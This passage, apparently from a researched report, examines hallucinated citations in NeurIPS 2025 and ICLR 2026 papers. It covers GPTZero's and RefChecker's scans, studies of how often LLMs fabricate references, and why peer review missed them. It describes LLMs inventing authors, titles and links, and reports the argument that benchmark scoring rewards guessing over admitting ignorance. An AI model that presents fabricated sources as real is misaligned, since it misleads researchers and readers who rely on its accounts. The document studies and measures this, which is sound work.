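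The number of false references is also a poor measure of AI use. An author who generates an entire bibliography with an LLM might end up with one false entry, while an author who asks an LLM for references for only one paragraph might paste in a dozen. Bibliography length matters too, but neither GPTZero nor Ansari reports it.

GPTZero's labels do not support the inference either. None of the four papers with the most entries has a label, and the two papers that GPTZero labelled as likely AI-generated have two entries each. The labels are weak evidence, but Ansari bases the inference only on the counts.

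### The "NFL-BA" reference

One of the two listed entries in "NFL-BA" led Ansari to propose another way false references might spread. The entry cites "Neuralrgb-d", supposedly a 2022 conference paper on estimating depth, with six authors. Ansari found an identical reference in the first version of a 2024 preprint, which Ansari took to be a different paper from "NFL-BA". Ansari suggested that an LLM had learned the false reference from the preprint during training and repeated it when someone used the model to write "NFL-BA".

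Ansari called this "contamination inheritance" and asked how many of the fabrications might have started the same way. If many had, better search tools would not be enough, and AI developers would also need to remove false references from their training data.

However, the preprint is an earlier version of "NFL-BA". The two versions have the same arXiv number, and the authors are the same as in the NeurIPS proceedings. The subtitle changed from one about endoscopy to a broader one about changing light. Both versions propose the same method and test it on the same set of colonoscopy videos with two of the same tracking systems, MonoGS and EndoGSLAM.

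The obvious explanation is that the false reference was already in the authors' bibliography in December 2024 and stayed there as they revised the paper. If so, a model need not have learned it from anyone else's work. LLMs may still repeat false references from their training data, but Ansari's only example is not evidence that they do.

The December 2024 draft contains another sign that the problem began in the bibliography. It credits NICE-SLAM, a real system for mapping indoor scenes, to the same six people, and then cites NICE-SLAM again with its actual authors. The draft therefore credited these six people with two different works more than five months before NeurIPS reviewers began reading submissions.

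## How does a false reference get into a finished paper?

"NFL-BA" probably had a false reference in its bibliography months before it was submitted to NeurIPS. Nobody has said publicly how the reference got there, and the same is true of nearly every other entry on GPTZero's list. Experiments with LLMs show which requests produce false references, and for a few papers in other fields, the authors or editors have explained what happened.

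### How an LLM writes a reference

An LLM without a search tool writes a reference one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of looking it up. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. If its training text contained thousands of copies of a reference, one continuation is far more likely than the rest, and the model reproduces the reference almost word for word. If there was one copy or none, many continuations are about equally likely, and the model fills in names, conferences and numbers that are common in papers on the subject.

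The "Freematch" entry on GPTZero's list could have started with an author asking an LLM for a reference to that method. The model would copy the name from the request, then add a subtitle typical of papers on partly labelled data and the names of people who publish on the subject. FlexMatch, an older method with a similar name, appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, so "NeurIPS" would be a likely conference to come next, and "2021" a likely year to follow it. Each part would fit the text before it, but the model would not check the finished entry against the real one from ICLR 2023. This is only a reconstruction, and a person who confused the two methods could have made the same mistake.

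In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' accuracy in naming a paper's authors depends on how often it is cited. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked who wrote them, without giving the models a search tool. The error rate for each paper was the share of all names, real and model-given, that appeared in only one of the two lists. It was above 98 percent in all three models for papers with at most two citations, which made up 37 percent of the 1.9 million papers the team sampled from. For the most cited papers, it was 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions did not let the models decline to answer, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

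Some of the errors resemble those on GPTZero's list. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it still missed the first author in 42 percent of cases and the tenth in 71 percent. For papers with a single author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them false.

The models often contain more information than they can produce on request. When Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o four complete author lists, it usually picked the right one, even for papers with at most two citations (79 percent, after correcting for lucky guesses). It did worse, but still far better than chance, when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author.

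*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested 100 references from GPT-4.1 and found that the model reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, but publication years did not.

### Why a model guesses

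Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both main stages of training discourage LLMs from answering "I don't know". For example, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and Kalai and colleagues use this to prove a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors:

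error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would wrongly sort a statement as true or false, if half the statements were true and half were random errors. The second term is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a fact follows no pattern and is not in the training text, sorting is no better than chance, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the lower limit on the error rate approaches 100 percent.

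Their main example is birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. References to obscure papers are similar, since Zhong and colleagues found that two large open collections of training text hardly mention papers with fewer than five citations. The comparison is loose, though, because a paper's subject gives some clue to its authors, while a person's name gives no clue to their birthday.

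The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Developers judge their progress partly by standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90 percent confident, and taking off nine points for a wrong answer. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would then lose three points on average.

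This second part, an argument about incentives, is less certain than the proof. Developers can also train models to decline without waiting for the tests to change. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52 percent of requests for a missing reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 15 percent, and each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3 percent.

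### How often do models invent references?

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computing. They looked up every title in databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invented if they found no title at least 90 percent similar. Half of the 331,809 references failed this test. The failure rate was lowest for DeepSeek-V3.1, at 14 percent, and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, at 95 percent. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 percent for GPT-5 and 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison used only titles, so a reference with a real title but false authors passed.

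The average share of invented references ranged from 29 percent in computational linguistics to 80 percent in digital libraries. It varied even more with the date on the reference. The models invented 28 percent of the references they dated to 2000 and 99 percent of those they dated to 2025. The models came out in late 2024 and 2025, so their training text could have included few papers from 2025.

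*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers ten models and four fields, and reports rates of false references from 11 to 57 percent. These rates are probably too high. They include every reference that scored below 80 out of 100 when compared with three databases, but another model checked 75 references that scored 65 to 79 and judged 71 of them genuine. If all references in that band count as real, the range falls to 9 to 24 percent. Of the references that still had no match, about three-quarters were garbled versions of real titles, and about one in seven resembled no indexed work.

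All ten models also invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" works than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. When asked a question without a request for references, they gave no formal references in any of 3,030 answers.

Topaz and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary writing. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it, again without search. Of 24,518 answers, 55 percent gave a title the team could not find in any of four databases. The rate was 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined half the requests, and 98 percent for the small model Ministral 3B.

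A real title was no guarantee of a correct reference. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right in 97 percent of cases and the year in 96 percent, but the author list was right in only 52 percent. Typically the first author was correct and the others were invented, much like the references with added authors that Cui described to Goldman. Models that were about equally good at finding a real paper could differ widely on its authors:

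| Model | Answers with a real paper and a working identifier | Author list right in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 22% |

No model got every detail right in more than 55 percent of its answers. But in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the team removed was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. In those passages, the models rarely repeated the published fabrication and usually generated a different one. This is some evidence against Ansari's idea that models learn false references from published papers and pass them on.

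Rates for the same model vary from test to test. Llama 4 Maverick invented 46 percent of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues but 12 percent in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* under the looser match. Progress over time is also uneven. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Topaz and colleagues tested five models from 2026 and found that they still invented 35 percent of their references combined, although the tasks were different. The older models are the relevant ones for the NeurIPS 2025 papers, because reviewers received those papers in May 2025.

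### How much does search help?

Many chat products can now search the web before they answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search turned on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were fully correct.

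Most of the faults were omissions rather than hallucinations. About 10 percent of fields were missing, often the issue number or DOI, while 1.8 percent were made up and 1.0 percent came from a different paper or the wrong version. But the main scoring counted an author list as correct if the first surname was right. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames, the share of correct author lists fell from 91 to 80 percent, partly because of cut-off lists and spelling differences.

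Accuracy still depended on how well known a paper was. The models got 93 percent of the fields right for popular papers, 82 percent for rarely cited ones and 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. When the models revised their entries against published records fetched by a program, 78 percent of the entries were fully correct, more than with search alone.

This task is easier than finding support for a sentence, because the user already knows the paper exists. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in longer conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without search and in more than 30 percent with it. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search, but they turned it on through an outside service that may not have activated each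 company's full search tool.

Search tools can also produce false links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 percent were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests they never existed, although the archive does not hold every page. Google's "deep research" system, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, had the highest rate, and OpenAI's had 3.5 percent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models with web search a program for testing links, the share of links the program confirmed as dead fell below 1 percent.

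### Routes into a manuscript

The most direct way is for a writer to ask an LLM for references that support a sentence and paste in the answer. The experiments show that this often produces false references, and some researchers don't check them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they cited papers that an AI had suggested without reading them. No author on GPTZero's list has publicly described doing this, so it is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for those papers.

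The NeurIPS board raised a more innocent possibility, in which an author gives an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asks for BibTeX. Rao and Callison-Burch's test shows that such requests can produce errors even with search. "AutoSciDACT" is the closest thing to a confirmed case on GPTZero's list. Its authors named the real paper they meant but did not say what generated the false reference.

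An LLM can also introduce errors into a correct list. When asked to reformat a bibliography, it normally rewrites the whole list, so it can change or add entries. Jessica says a friend, rushing to meet a deadline, gave an LLM a full set of correct references and asked it to fix the formatting. After submitting the paper, the friend found that the model had added a nonexistent work by the friend and several renowned researchers. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but an editor has described a similar case on the record. Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) describes a paper in *Environment and Planning E*, a geography journal, that was first submitted with correct references. One author then used ChatGPT to insert the citations and reference list, without telling the author who had submitted the paper,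 and this introduced the errors. The editor said that none of the incorrect references was made up.

Checking references with a chatbot carries the same risk. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, an author says he asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes, and that it "caused issues". Xu and colleagues had 13 models check 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models were right only 38 percent of the time on average. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, which suggests that the references in the test were unusually misleading.

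Another documented route is a placeholder that nobody replaces. Some entries on GPTZero's list contain unfilled template text, which either an LLM or a hurried person could have typed. A placeholder can also look like a finished reference. *How Fake References Slipped Into a Real Journal* describes an author who sometimes left AI-generated citations in a draft to verify later. The author sent Retraction Watch (2026) a replacement list, but its journalists could verify only four of the 21 sources. All 25 sources on a third list appeared to be real.

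Finally, an author can copy a false reference from another paper or a database. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at NeurIPS and two other AI conferences that cited AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the title "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The citation button on OpenReview supplied the wrong title, which probably explains most of the 16 errors.

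In the survey, 73 percent of researchers got their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button and 5 percent copied BibTeX from other papers. When asked, 39 of 94 admitted to pasting BibTeX without checking it. These percentages are rough because the survey was small and its respondents were volunteers.

### False references without AI

Researchers copied faulty references long before LLMs existed. Simkin and Roychowdhury found the same misprints repeated across citations of well-known papers. One misprint appeared 78 times, according to Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, and the two researchers estimated that authors copied 70 to 90 percent of citations from other papers' reference lists. The repeated misprints are good evidence of copying, but they don't show that authors never read the papers they cited, since someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere.

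Some older references cite work that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 paper at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from a 2021 systems conference. They searched the systems conference's full proceedings and found no such paper. USENIX Security took place in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so a chatbot is an unlikely source of the reference.

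Another reference, to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, appears in Google Scholar only as a citation in other papers. The volume and page numbers do not fit the journal, and Xu and colleagues could not find the article. They suggest that such references may point to internal or restricted documents. An author who searched for the title would still get a result, and might take it as proof that the article exists.

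Copied errors can also look like the work of an LLM. GPTZero treats a paraphrased title as a sign of AI, and the wrong AugMix title is a paraphrase, although an author could have got it by clicking a button. A reference with several invented coauthors is stronger evidence, because Topaz and colleagues repeatedly saw models make this error. But the author may have copied even that reference from someone who had used an LLM.

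## Why did peer review not catch them?

NeurIPS did not ask its reviewers to look up references. The 2025 review form covers quality, clarity, significance and originality. Citations come up only under originality, where NeurIPS asked whether it was clear how the work differed from earlier work, "with relevant citations provided". A reviewer answering that question looks for missing references, such as an older method the paper should have discussed, and that search would not reveal a false reference to a plausible method.

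Other advice in the reviewer guidelines drew attention away from the bibliography. NeurIPS asked for thorough comments on the technical work and told reviewers not to worry about minor formatting violations. It suggested caution with web links in papers, because a link could contain security vulnerabilities or record the reviewer's IP address. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 could mean they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. If NeurIPS accepted such reviews, it probably did not expect reviewers to check page numbers in citations.

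The NeurIPS organisers told area chairs in the *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) to make sure the papers they handled got high-quality reviews and to become familiar with the papers' technical contents.

### The instruction to flag hallucinations

The NeurIPS board, however, told Goldman that "in 2025, reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations". Neither the reviewer guidelines nor the conference's policy on LLMs contains such an instruction. In the policy, NeurIPS (2025) told reviewers that their rules had not changed, and the rest of the section for reviewers is mostly about confidentiality. The organisers may have given the instruction by email or on the website where reviewers worked, but the board did not quote it. The exact wording matters because reporting any hallucinations they happen to notice demands much less of reviewers than searching for them.

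The NeurIPS policy covered false references in the part for authors. It made authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they wrote it, and included citations of non-existent material as an example of incorrect content.

The policy also limited how reviewers could check references. They could use Google Scholar, but they could not share a submission with anyone else or any LLM. That would rule out uploading the paper to GPTZero's checker, an outside company's AI agent. A reviewer who followed the rules would have had to look up the references by hand or with a program on their own computer.

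In its handbook for the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) warned authors that there had been many cases of hallucinated citations. The handbook's review form still has no question about whether the references exist.

### How long would checking take?

Shmatko and colleagues blame much of the problem on the number of submissions, which has grown quickly:

| Year | Submissions to the main track | Increase since the previous row |
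|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | |
| 2023 | 12,343 | 30% |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 27% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 38% |

In their account of the 2025 review process, the NeurIPS program chairs counted 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. They did not report how many papers each person handled, but the totals allow a rough estimate. The average reviewer would have had 3.2 papers if each paper got three reviews, or 4.2 if each got four. The average area chair would have had about 13.

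NeurIPS recruited more reviewers as submissions grew, so the growth does not prove that individual reviewers had more work than before. The program chairs gave no reviewer numbers for earlier years. They were more concerned that recruiting on this scale made less experienced reviewers more likely to handle papers, and that even experienced ones might struggle with new topics. To make collusion harder, they had also relied more on automatic matching and less on reviewers' own bids for papers, which probably made the reviews noisier in other ways. A reviewer who does not know a subject well is less likely to notice an odd reference in it.

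Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already acknowledged in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that quality and punctuality were becoming harder to maintain as the conference grew.

How long a reviewer needs to check references by hand depends on how quickly they can find each one. The table below assumes 50 references per paper. In one minute, a reviewer can search for a title and glance at the authors and year if the right paper comes up first. In five minutes, they can also search the conference proceedings or journal volume.

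| Average time per reference | One paper | Three papers | Four papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 5 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 hours | 12.5 hours | 16.7 hours |

Doubtful references can take much longer to check. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that their software had failed to match, or about 158 per person. They did not report the hours, and the team may have been working part-time. They concluded that it is unrealistic to expect reviewers to check 30 to 50 references per paper.

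Each reviewer might be able to find five to seven extra hours in a review period of almost five weeks, but most of the work would be wasted. If three reviewers per submission checked every reference at two minutes each, they would spend about 108,000 hours in total. They would check each reference three times, and NeurIPS went on to reject about three-quarters of the papers.

Spot checks would be faster but would often fail. If two of a paper's 50 references are false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19 percent chance of picking at least one false reference. Three reviewers working independently would have a 47 percent chance between them. Almost all the papers on GPTZero's list have only one or two listed entries. If the paper with 13 also had 50 references, a single reviewer's chance would be about 79 percent.

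Many reviewers probably do little to check references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a reference was fake. About three-quarters of all respondents, including those who had not reviewed, thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors. The survey included few reviewers, and they may not have reviewed for NeurIPS.

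### Did the reviewers see these references?

Shmatko and colleagues write that the three or more reviewers of each paper "missed" the hallucinated citations. However, the reviewers had read an earlier version of each paper than the one GPTZero scanned. GPTZero scanned the published, camera-ready versions, which authors upload after acceptance.

Authors can change a good deal at that stage. In its author FAQ, NeurIPS (2025) allowed no revisions during the review period, but after acceptance it let authors edit even the title and abstract, as long as these stayed close to the original. Under the formatting rules, accepted papers get an extra page of content, and references have no page limit. In 2024, NeurIPS told authors to address the reviewers' comments in the final version and suggested, as a rule of thumb, no more than 10 percent new material. In its poster instructions, NeurIPS (2025)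 also promised a short period after the conference when authors could update their files again.

A false reference could easily enter a paper during these revisions. For example, a reviewer might ask for a longer discussion of related work, and the author might get an LLM to draft a paragraph with citations after the reviewers had finished.

Comparing the submitted and published files would show which references the reviewers were given. NeurIPS does not say in its FAQ whether the public can see the submitted files. It does publish the reviews and discussions of accepted papers, so anyone could check whether a reviewer questioned a listed reference and the author left it in anyway. Shmatko and colleagues do not report doing either check.

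Preprints can sometimes indicate whether a false citation was in the version reviewers received. The false "Neuralrgb-d" reference in "NFL-BA" was already in the December 2024 draft, so it was very probably in the reviewers' version. That is good evidence for one of the 51 papers. The same comparison would be possible for any other listed paper with a preprint from around the time of submission.

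Evidence from computational linguistics suggests that review stops some papers with false references. *HalluCitation Matters* found that papers with suspect references were less common among accepted papers than among submissions. Reviewers may have noticed the references, or the papers may have been weaker in other ways, which the study did not assess. ACL (2026), a leading conference in the field, reported that its reviewers had identified many non-existent references, but a later check of the camera-ready versions found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Reviewers may have missed some of these references, and authors may have added others after the review.

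GPTZero's NeurIPS list includes only accepted papers, so it cannot show how many submissions with false references the reviewers rejected.

### The scan of papers under review at ICLR

GPTZero's earlier scan of ICLR submissions is better evidence about reviewers, because the papers were still under review. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, December 2025) describes a check of 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions. The software flagged 90 papers with at least one reference it could not find online. After a human check, 50 of the 90 remained, and GPTZero published one false reference from each.

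Those 50 papers are 17 percent of the sample, compared with about 1 percent of the accepted papers that GPTZero scanned at NeurIPS. The two figures are hard to compare because Esau and colleagues call the 300 papers a "sample set" without explaining how they chose them, so the sample may not have been random. If it were random, the full set of submissions would contain about 3,300 affected papers, but they expected to find only hundreds.

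The scan also shows how much checking people still have to do after the software runs. In BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost calculated that a tool with 99 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 200 of ICLR's 20,000 submissions. GPTZero's staff confirmed no hallucination in 250 of the papers in its own sample, but the software had flagged 40 of them, or 16 percent.

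According to Esau and colleagues, three to five experts had reviewed each of the 50 papers. Under the headline, they write that these reviewers missed the hallucinations, but in the article they write that "most" did. They do not report how many reviewers noticed something or how they checked this, nor do they say whether any authors had revised their papers after the reviewers read them.

The table gives each paper's average rating out of 10:

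| Average rating | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated citation |
|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2 |
| 5.0 to 6.0 | 3 |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 10 |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 13 |
| 2.0 to 2.8 | 14 |
| Below 2.0 | 8 |

Esau and colleagues stressed that some papers had average ratings of 8, which would almost certainly have got them accepted, but only two of the 50 did. BetaKit extended this prediction to the whole group, although 45 had averages of 4.5 or lower and the median was 3.0. Reviewers thought poorly of most of these papers, whether or not they had noticed the references. It is unclear whether the papers were rated lower than usual, because Esau and colleagues do not give ratings for the other 250.

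The two papers with high ratings are still a problem for peer review, because at least some of the reviewers who liked them probably had a version containing a false reference. A low rating does not solve the problem either, since authors can submit a rejected paper with the same bibliography to another conference.

### Which false references pass a quick look?

Ansari suggests that a busy reviewer might quickly check whether a reference's title suits the subject, whether its link works, and whether the names are familiar. Many of the NeurIPS entries would pass at least one of these checks. Ansari did not ask reviewers how they read a bibliography, so this is a reasonable guess.

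The errors in the references of the two top-rated ICLR papers would be easy to overlook. "MixtureVitae", a paper about training data for language models, cites a real and widely used test of what such models know. The first three authors listed are correct, but the other seven did not write it, and GPTZero says some of them do not exist. A reviewer who knows the test would recognise the title and the first few names, and would have little reason to read the rest. "TamperTok", a paper on finding altered regions in images, also cites a real paper but gets every author wrong. In both cases, a search for the title would find a real paper, and a reviewer would notice the error only by comparing the author lists.

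Four of the five highest-rated papers cite a real paper under mostly or entirely false authors. GPTZero's comments describe a real title with wrong authors for only nine of the other 45. Five papers are too few to draw a conclusion from, but reviewers may find such errors harder to spot, or people who write better papers may know which work they want to cite and use an LLM only to write out the reference.

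A reference with an identifier for another paper is easier to detect than Ansari suggests, because a reviewer who opens the link only has to read the title on the page. Ansari rates these references as "very hard" to detect because a reviewer who sees the link open may assume that the reference is correct. They are hard to detect only if the reviewer never clicks on the link or checks only that it works.

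Reviewers should have noticed the eight NeurIPS entries that contain template text or list only stock names as authors. The ICLR list has similar cases. One reference links to "example.com", an address reserved for examples, and another identifies nearly all of its 13 authors only by pairs of initials. The papers with these two references had average ratings of 1.5 and 1.6, so they were unlikely to be accepted anyway.

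At NeurIPS, however, references with template text appeared in accepted papers. Ansari takes this as a sign that checking citations is not part of normal reviewing at top conferences, which fits the instructions NeurIPS gave. An author may also have added the template text to the final version after review. In either case, the authors could still have corrected the reference when they uploaded the camera-ready file.

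## How common are hallucinated citations at NeurIPS and elsewhere?

GPTZero's list covers about 1 percent of the NeurIPS 2025 papers it scanned. But *Phantom References*, a July 2026 audit by Russinovich and colleagues, reports that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two references that are probably hallucinated. That would be about 265 of the 5,290 accepted papers.

### How RefChecker works

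Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker, a free program they built for the purpose, to audit the camera-ready versions of papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and USENIX Security. Russinovich's documentation, *RefChecker*, describes how the program handles a bibliography.

RefChecker looks up each reference in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref. It sets a reference aside for a closer look in any of these cases:

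- None of the three databases has the work.
- The DOI or arXiv number belongs to a different paper.
- The link is broken or opens something else.
- The reference has three or more authors, and fewer than 60 percent of them match.

An LLM then searches the web for the exact title, authors and place of publication. It rates the reference as likely to be a hallucination, unlikely to be one, or uncertain.

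The audit's narrow definition of a hallucinated citation includes works that do not exist and real works with a substantially wrong author list. It excludes wrong years and conferences, small variations in names, and preprints that have since appeared in a journal. The one-in-twenty figure also covers only references that look like academic papers, so a blog post that has gone offline should not count.

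"MixtureVitae", one of the ICLR papers on GPTZero's earlier list, cites a real paper but gets only three of its ten authors right, so RefChecker would set the reference aside under its author rule. The documentation gives a contrasting example, a reference to a famous image recognition paper that names the first author as "Jian He" instead of Kaiming He. The other three authors are correct, and RefChecker rates the reference as unlikely to be a hallucination. GPTZero might have listed it, because it counts altered author names among the signs of an LLM.

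USENIX Security had about the same rate as NeurIPS in 2025. Russinovich and colleagues also found papers with five or more hallucinated references, and likely cases in award-winning papers, so the problem is not limited to papers that were barely accepted. Scanning one whole conference cost about four cents per paper. At that price, checking every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper would cost a little over $200.

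### Share of papers and share of references

Russinovich and colleagues report that hallucinated references usually make up less than 1 percent of all references. This is compatible with one paper in twenty having at least one hallucinated reference, because each paper has dozens of references.

If each paper had 50 references, the 4,841 papers GPTZero scanned would contain about 242,000 references. The 100 citations it listed would be 0.04 percent of those references, but they come from 1.05 percent of the papers, so the paper-level rate would be about 25 times the reference-level rate.

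The relationship also depends on how the false references are spread. The next table assumes that they fall at random across papers with 50 references each:

| Share of references that are false | Papers with at least one | Papers with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 0.7% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 39% | 8.9% |

If hallucinated citations were spread randomly at GPTZero's rate of 0.04 percent, only about one of the 4,841 papers would contain two or more of the citations it listed. The actual number is 29. GPTZero may have favoured papers with several examples when it chose what to publish, but a gap this large suggests that hallucinated citations cluster. That would make sense if they come from a few authors' habits, since an author who pastes in one unchecked reference will often paste in another.

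### Why is the RefChecker figure so much higher than GPTZero's?

The gap is wider than the figures of 5 percent and 1.1 percent suggest, because RefChecker's 5 percent counts only papers with at least two hallucinated references. On GPTZero's list, 29 papers have at least two, which is 0.6 percent of the papers scanned. By that measure, RefChecker's rate is about eight times as high.

This is partly because GPTZero listed only 100 of the hundreds of hallucinated citations it said it had found. If 265 papers have at least two each, the NeurIPS 2025 papers contain at least 530 in total, which would still fit "hundreds".

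Differences in definition probably do not explain much, since RefChecker's definition is narrower in several respects. It does not count a wrong conference or a slightly altered author list, both of which appear in entries that GPTZero published.

Whether a person checked the results may matter more. GPTZero's staff examined each entry before publishing it and could drop any that looked like an ordinary mistake. RefChecker's results come from an LLM with a search engine, which can miss real works, especially recent or unpublished ones. One of GPTZero's entries was a real manuscript that had not yet appeared in a journal, and a web search in 2025 might well have missed it.

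The table above also shows how much such errors could inflate the count, if its first column is read as the share of real references that RefChecker wrongly calls hallucinated. At 0.1 percent, random errors would put two false alarms in only about one paper in a thousand, so nearly all of the one in twenty papers counted would be genuine cases. At 0.7 percent, false alarms alone would account for all of them. The error rate cannot be much higher than that, because RefChecker usually flags less than 1 percent of references, rightly or wrongly.

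Requiring two hallucinated references per paper therefore removes most random errors. But false alarms can cluster too, for example when a program misreads a page of the bibliography or when a paper cites a lot of unpublished work. The study of computational linguistics conferences, *HalluCitation Matters*, gives some idea of how much several flags prove. A program looked for references with no matching title in several databases, and the researchers then checked them by hand:

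| Unmatched references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 (82%) |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Two unmatched references were usually a false alarm. RefChecker should be more accurate because it searches the web before classifying a reference, whereas the program in the other study only compared titles. Still, its result is best read as an estimate for the whole conference, and a person would need to check any particular paper before making an accusation.

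GPTZero's list shows that at least 50 or so NeurIPS 2025 papers contain references that are false as printed, and readers can look up most of them. RefChecker's count is more useful for comparing conferences and years, because the program applied the same rules to all of them.

### GhostCite: eight conferences from 2020 to 2025

Xu and colleagues also included NeurIPS 2025 in *GhostCite*. They collected 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four security conferences. Their software extracted 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 whose titles did not closely match any work it could find.

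The team then checked every flagged reference by hand at least twice. More than half, 1,301, were real, and another 490 were websites, software and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 percent of the total. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025.

Not all of these are hallucinated. Xu and colleagues classed 136 of the 739 as errors in references to real works. One 2021 paper, for example, cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", but the real title is much longer and worded differently. The researchers could not trace the other 603. One of those, in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article on watermarking source code in the "Journal of Software Engineering".

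These results are hard to reconcile with RefChecker's. Xu and colleagues counted any paper with at least one invalid reference, and their 2025 rate of 1.61 percent corresponds to about 235 papers across all eight conferences. Even if all of them had been at NeurIPS, they would make up only 4.4 percent of its papers.

One reason is that Xu and colleagues compared only titles, as they did in their test of LLMs. Comparing only titles would miss at least 12 of the 100 entries on GPTZero's list. The software may also have accepted some nonexistent references, because a Google Scholar search can match a false reference to a copy of itself.

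Xu and colleagues had people check 400 of the references that the software had passed, and they found no invalid ones. But the sample was too small to rule out a rare problem. Up to about 0.7 percent of the passed references could still be invalid, or some 16,000 in the whole collection. The 1.61 percent figure is therefore a minimum for 2025, while RefChecker's may be somewhat too high. The two studies do not show where between them the true rate lies.

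### Computational linguistics

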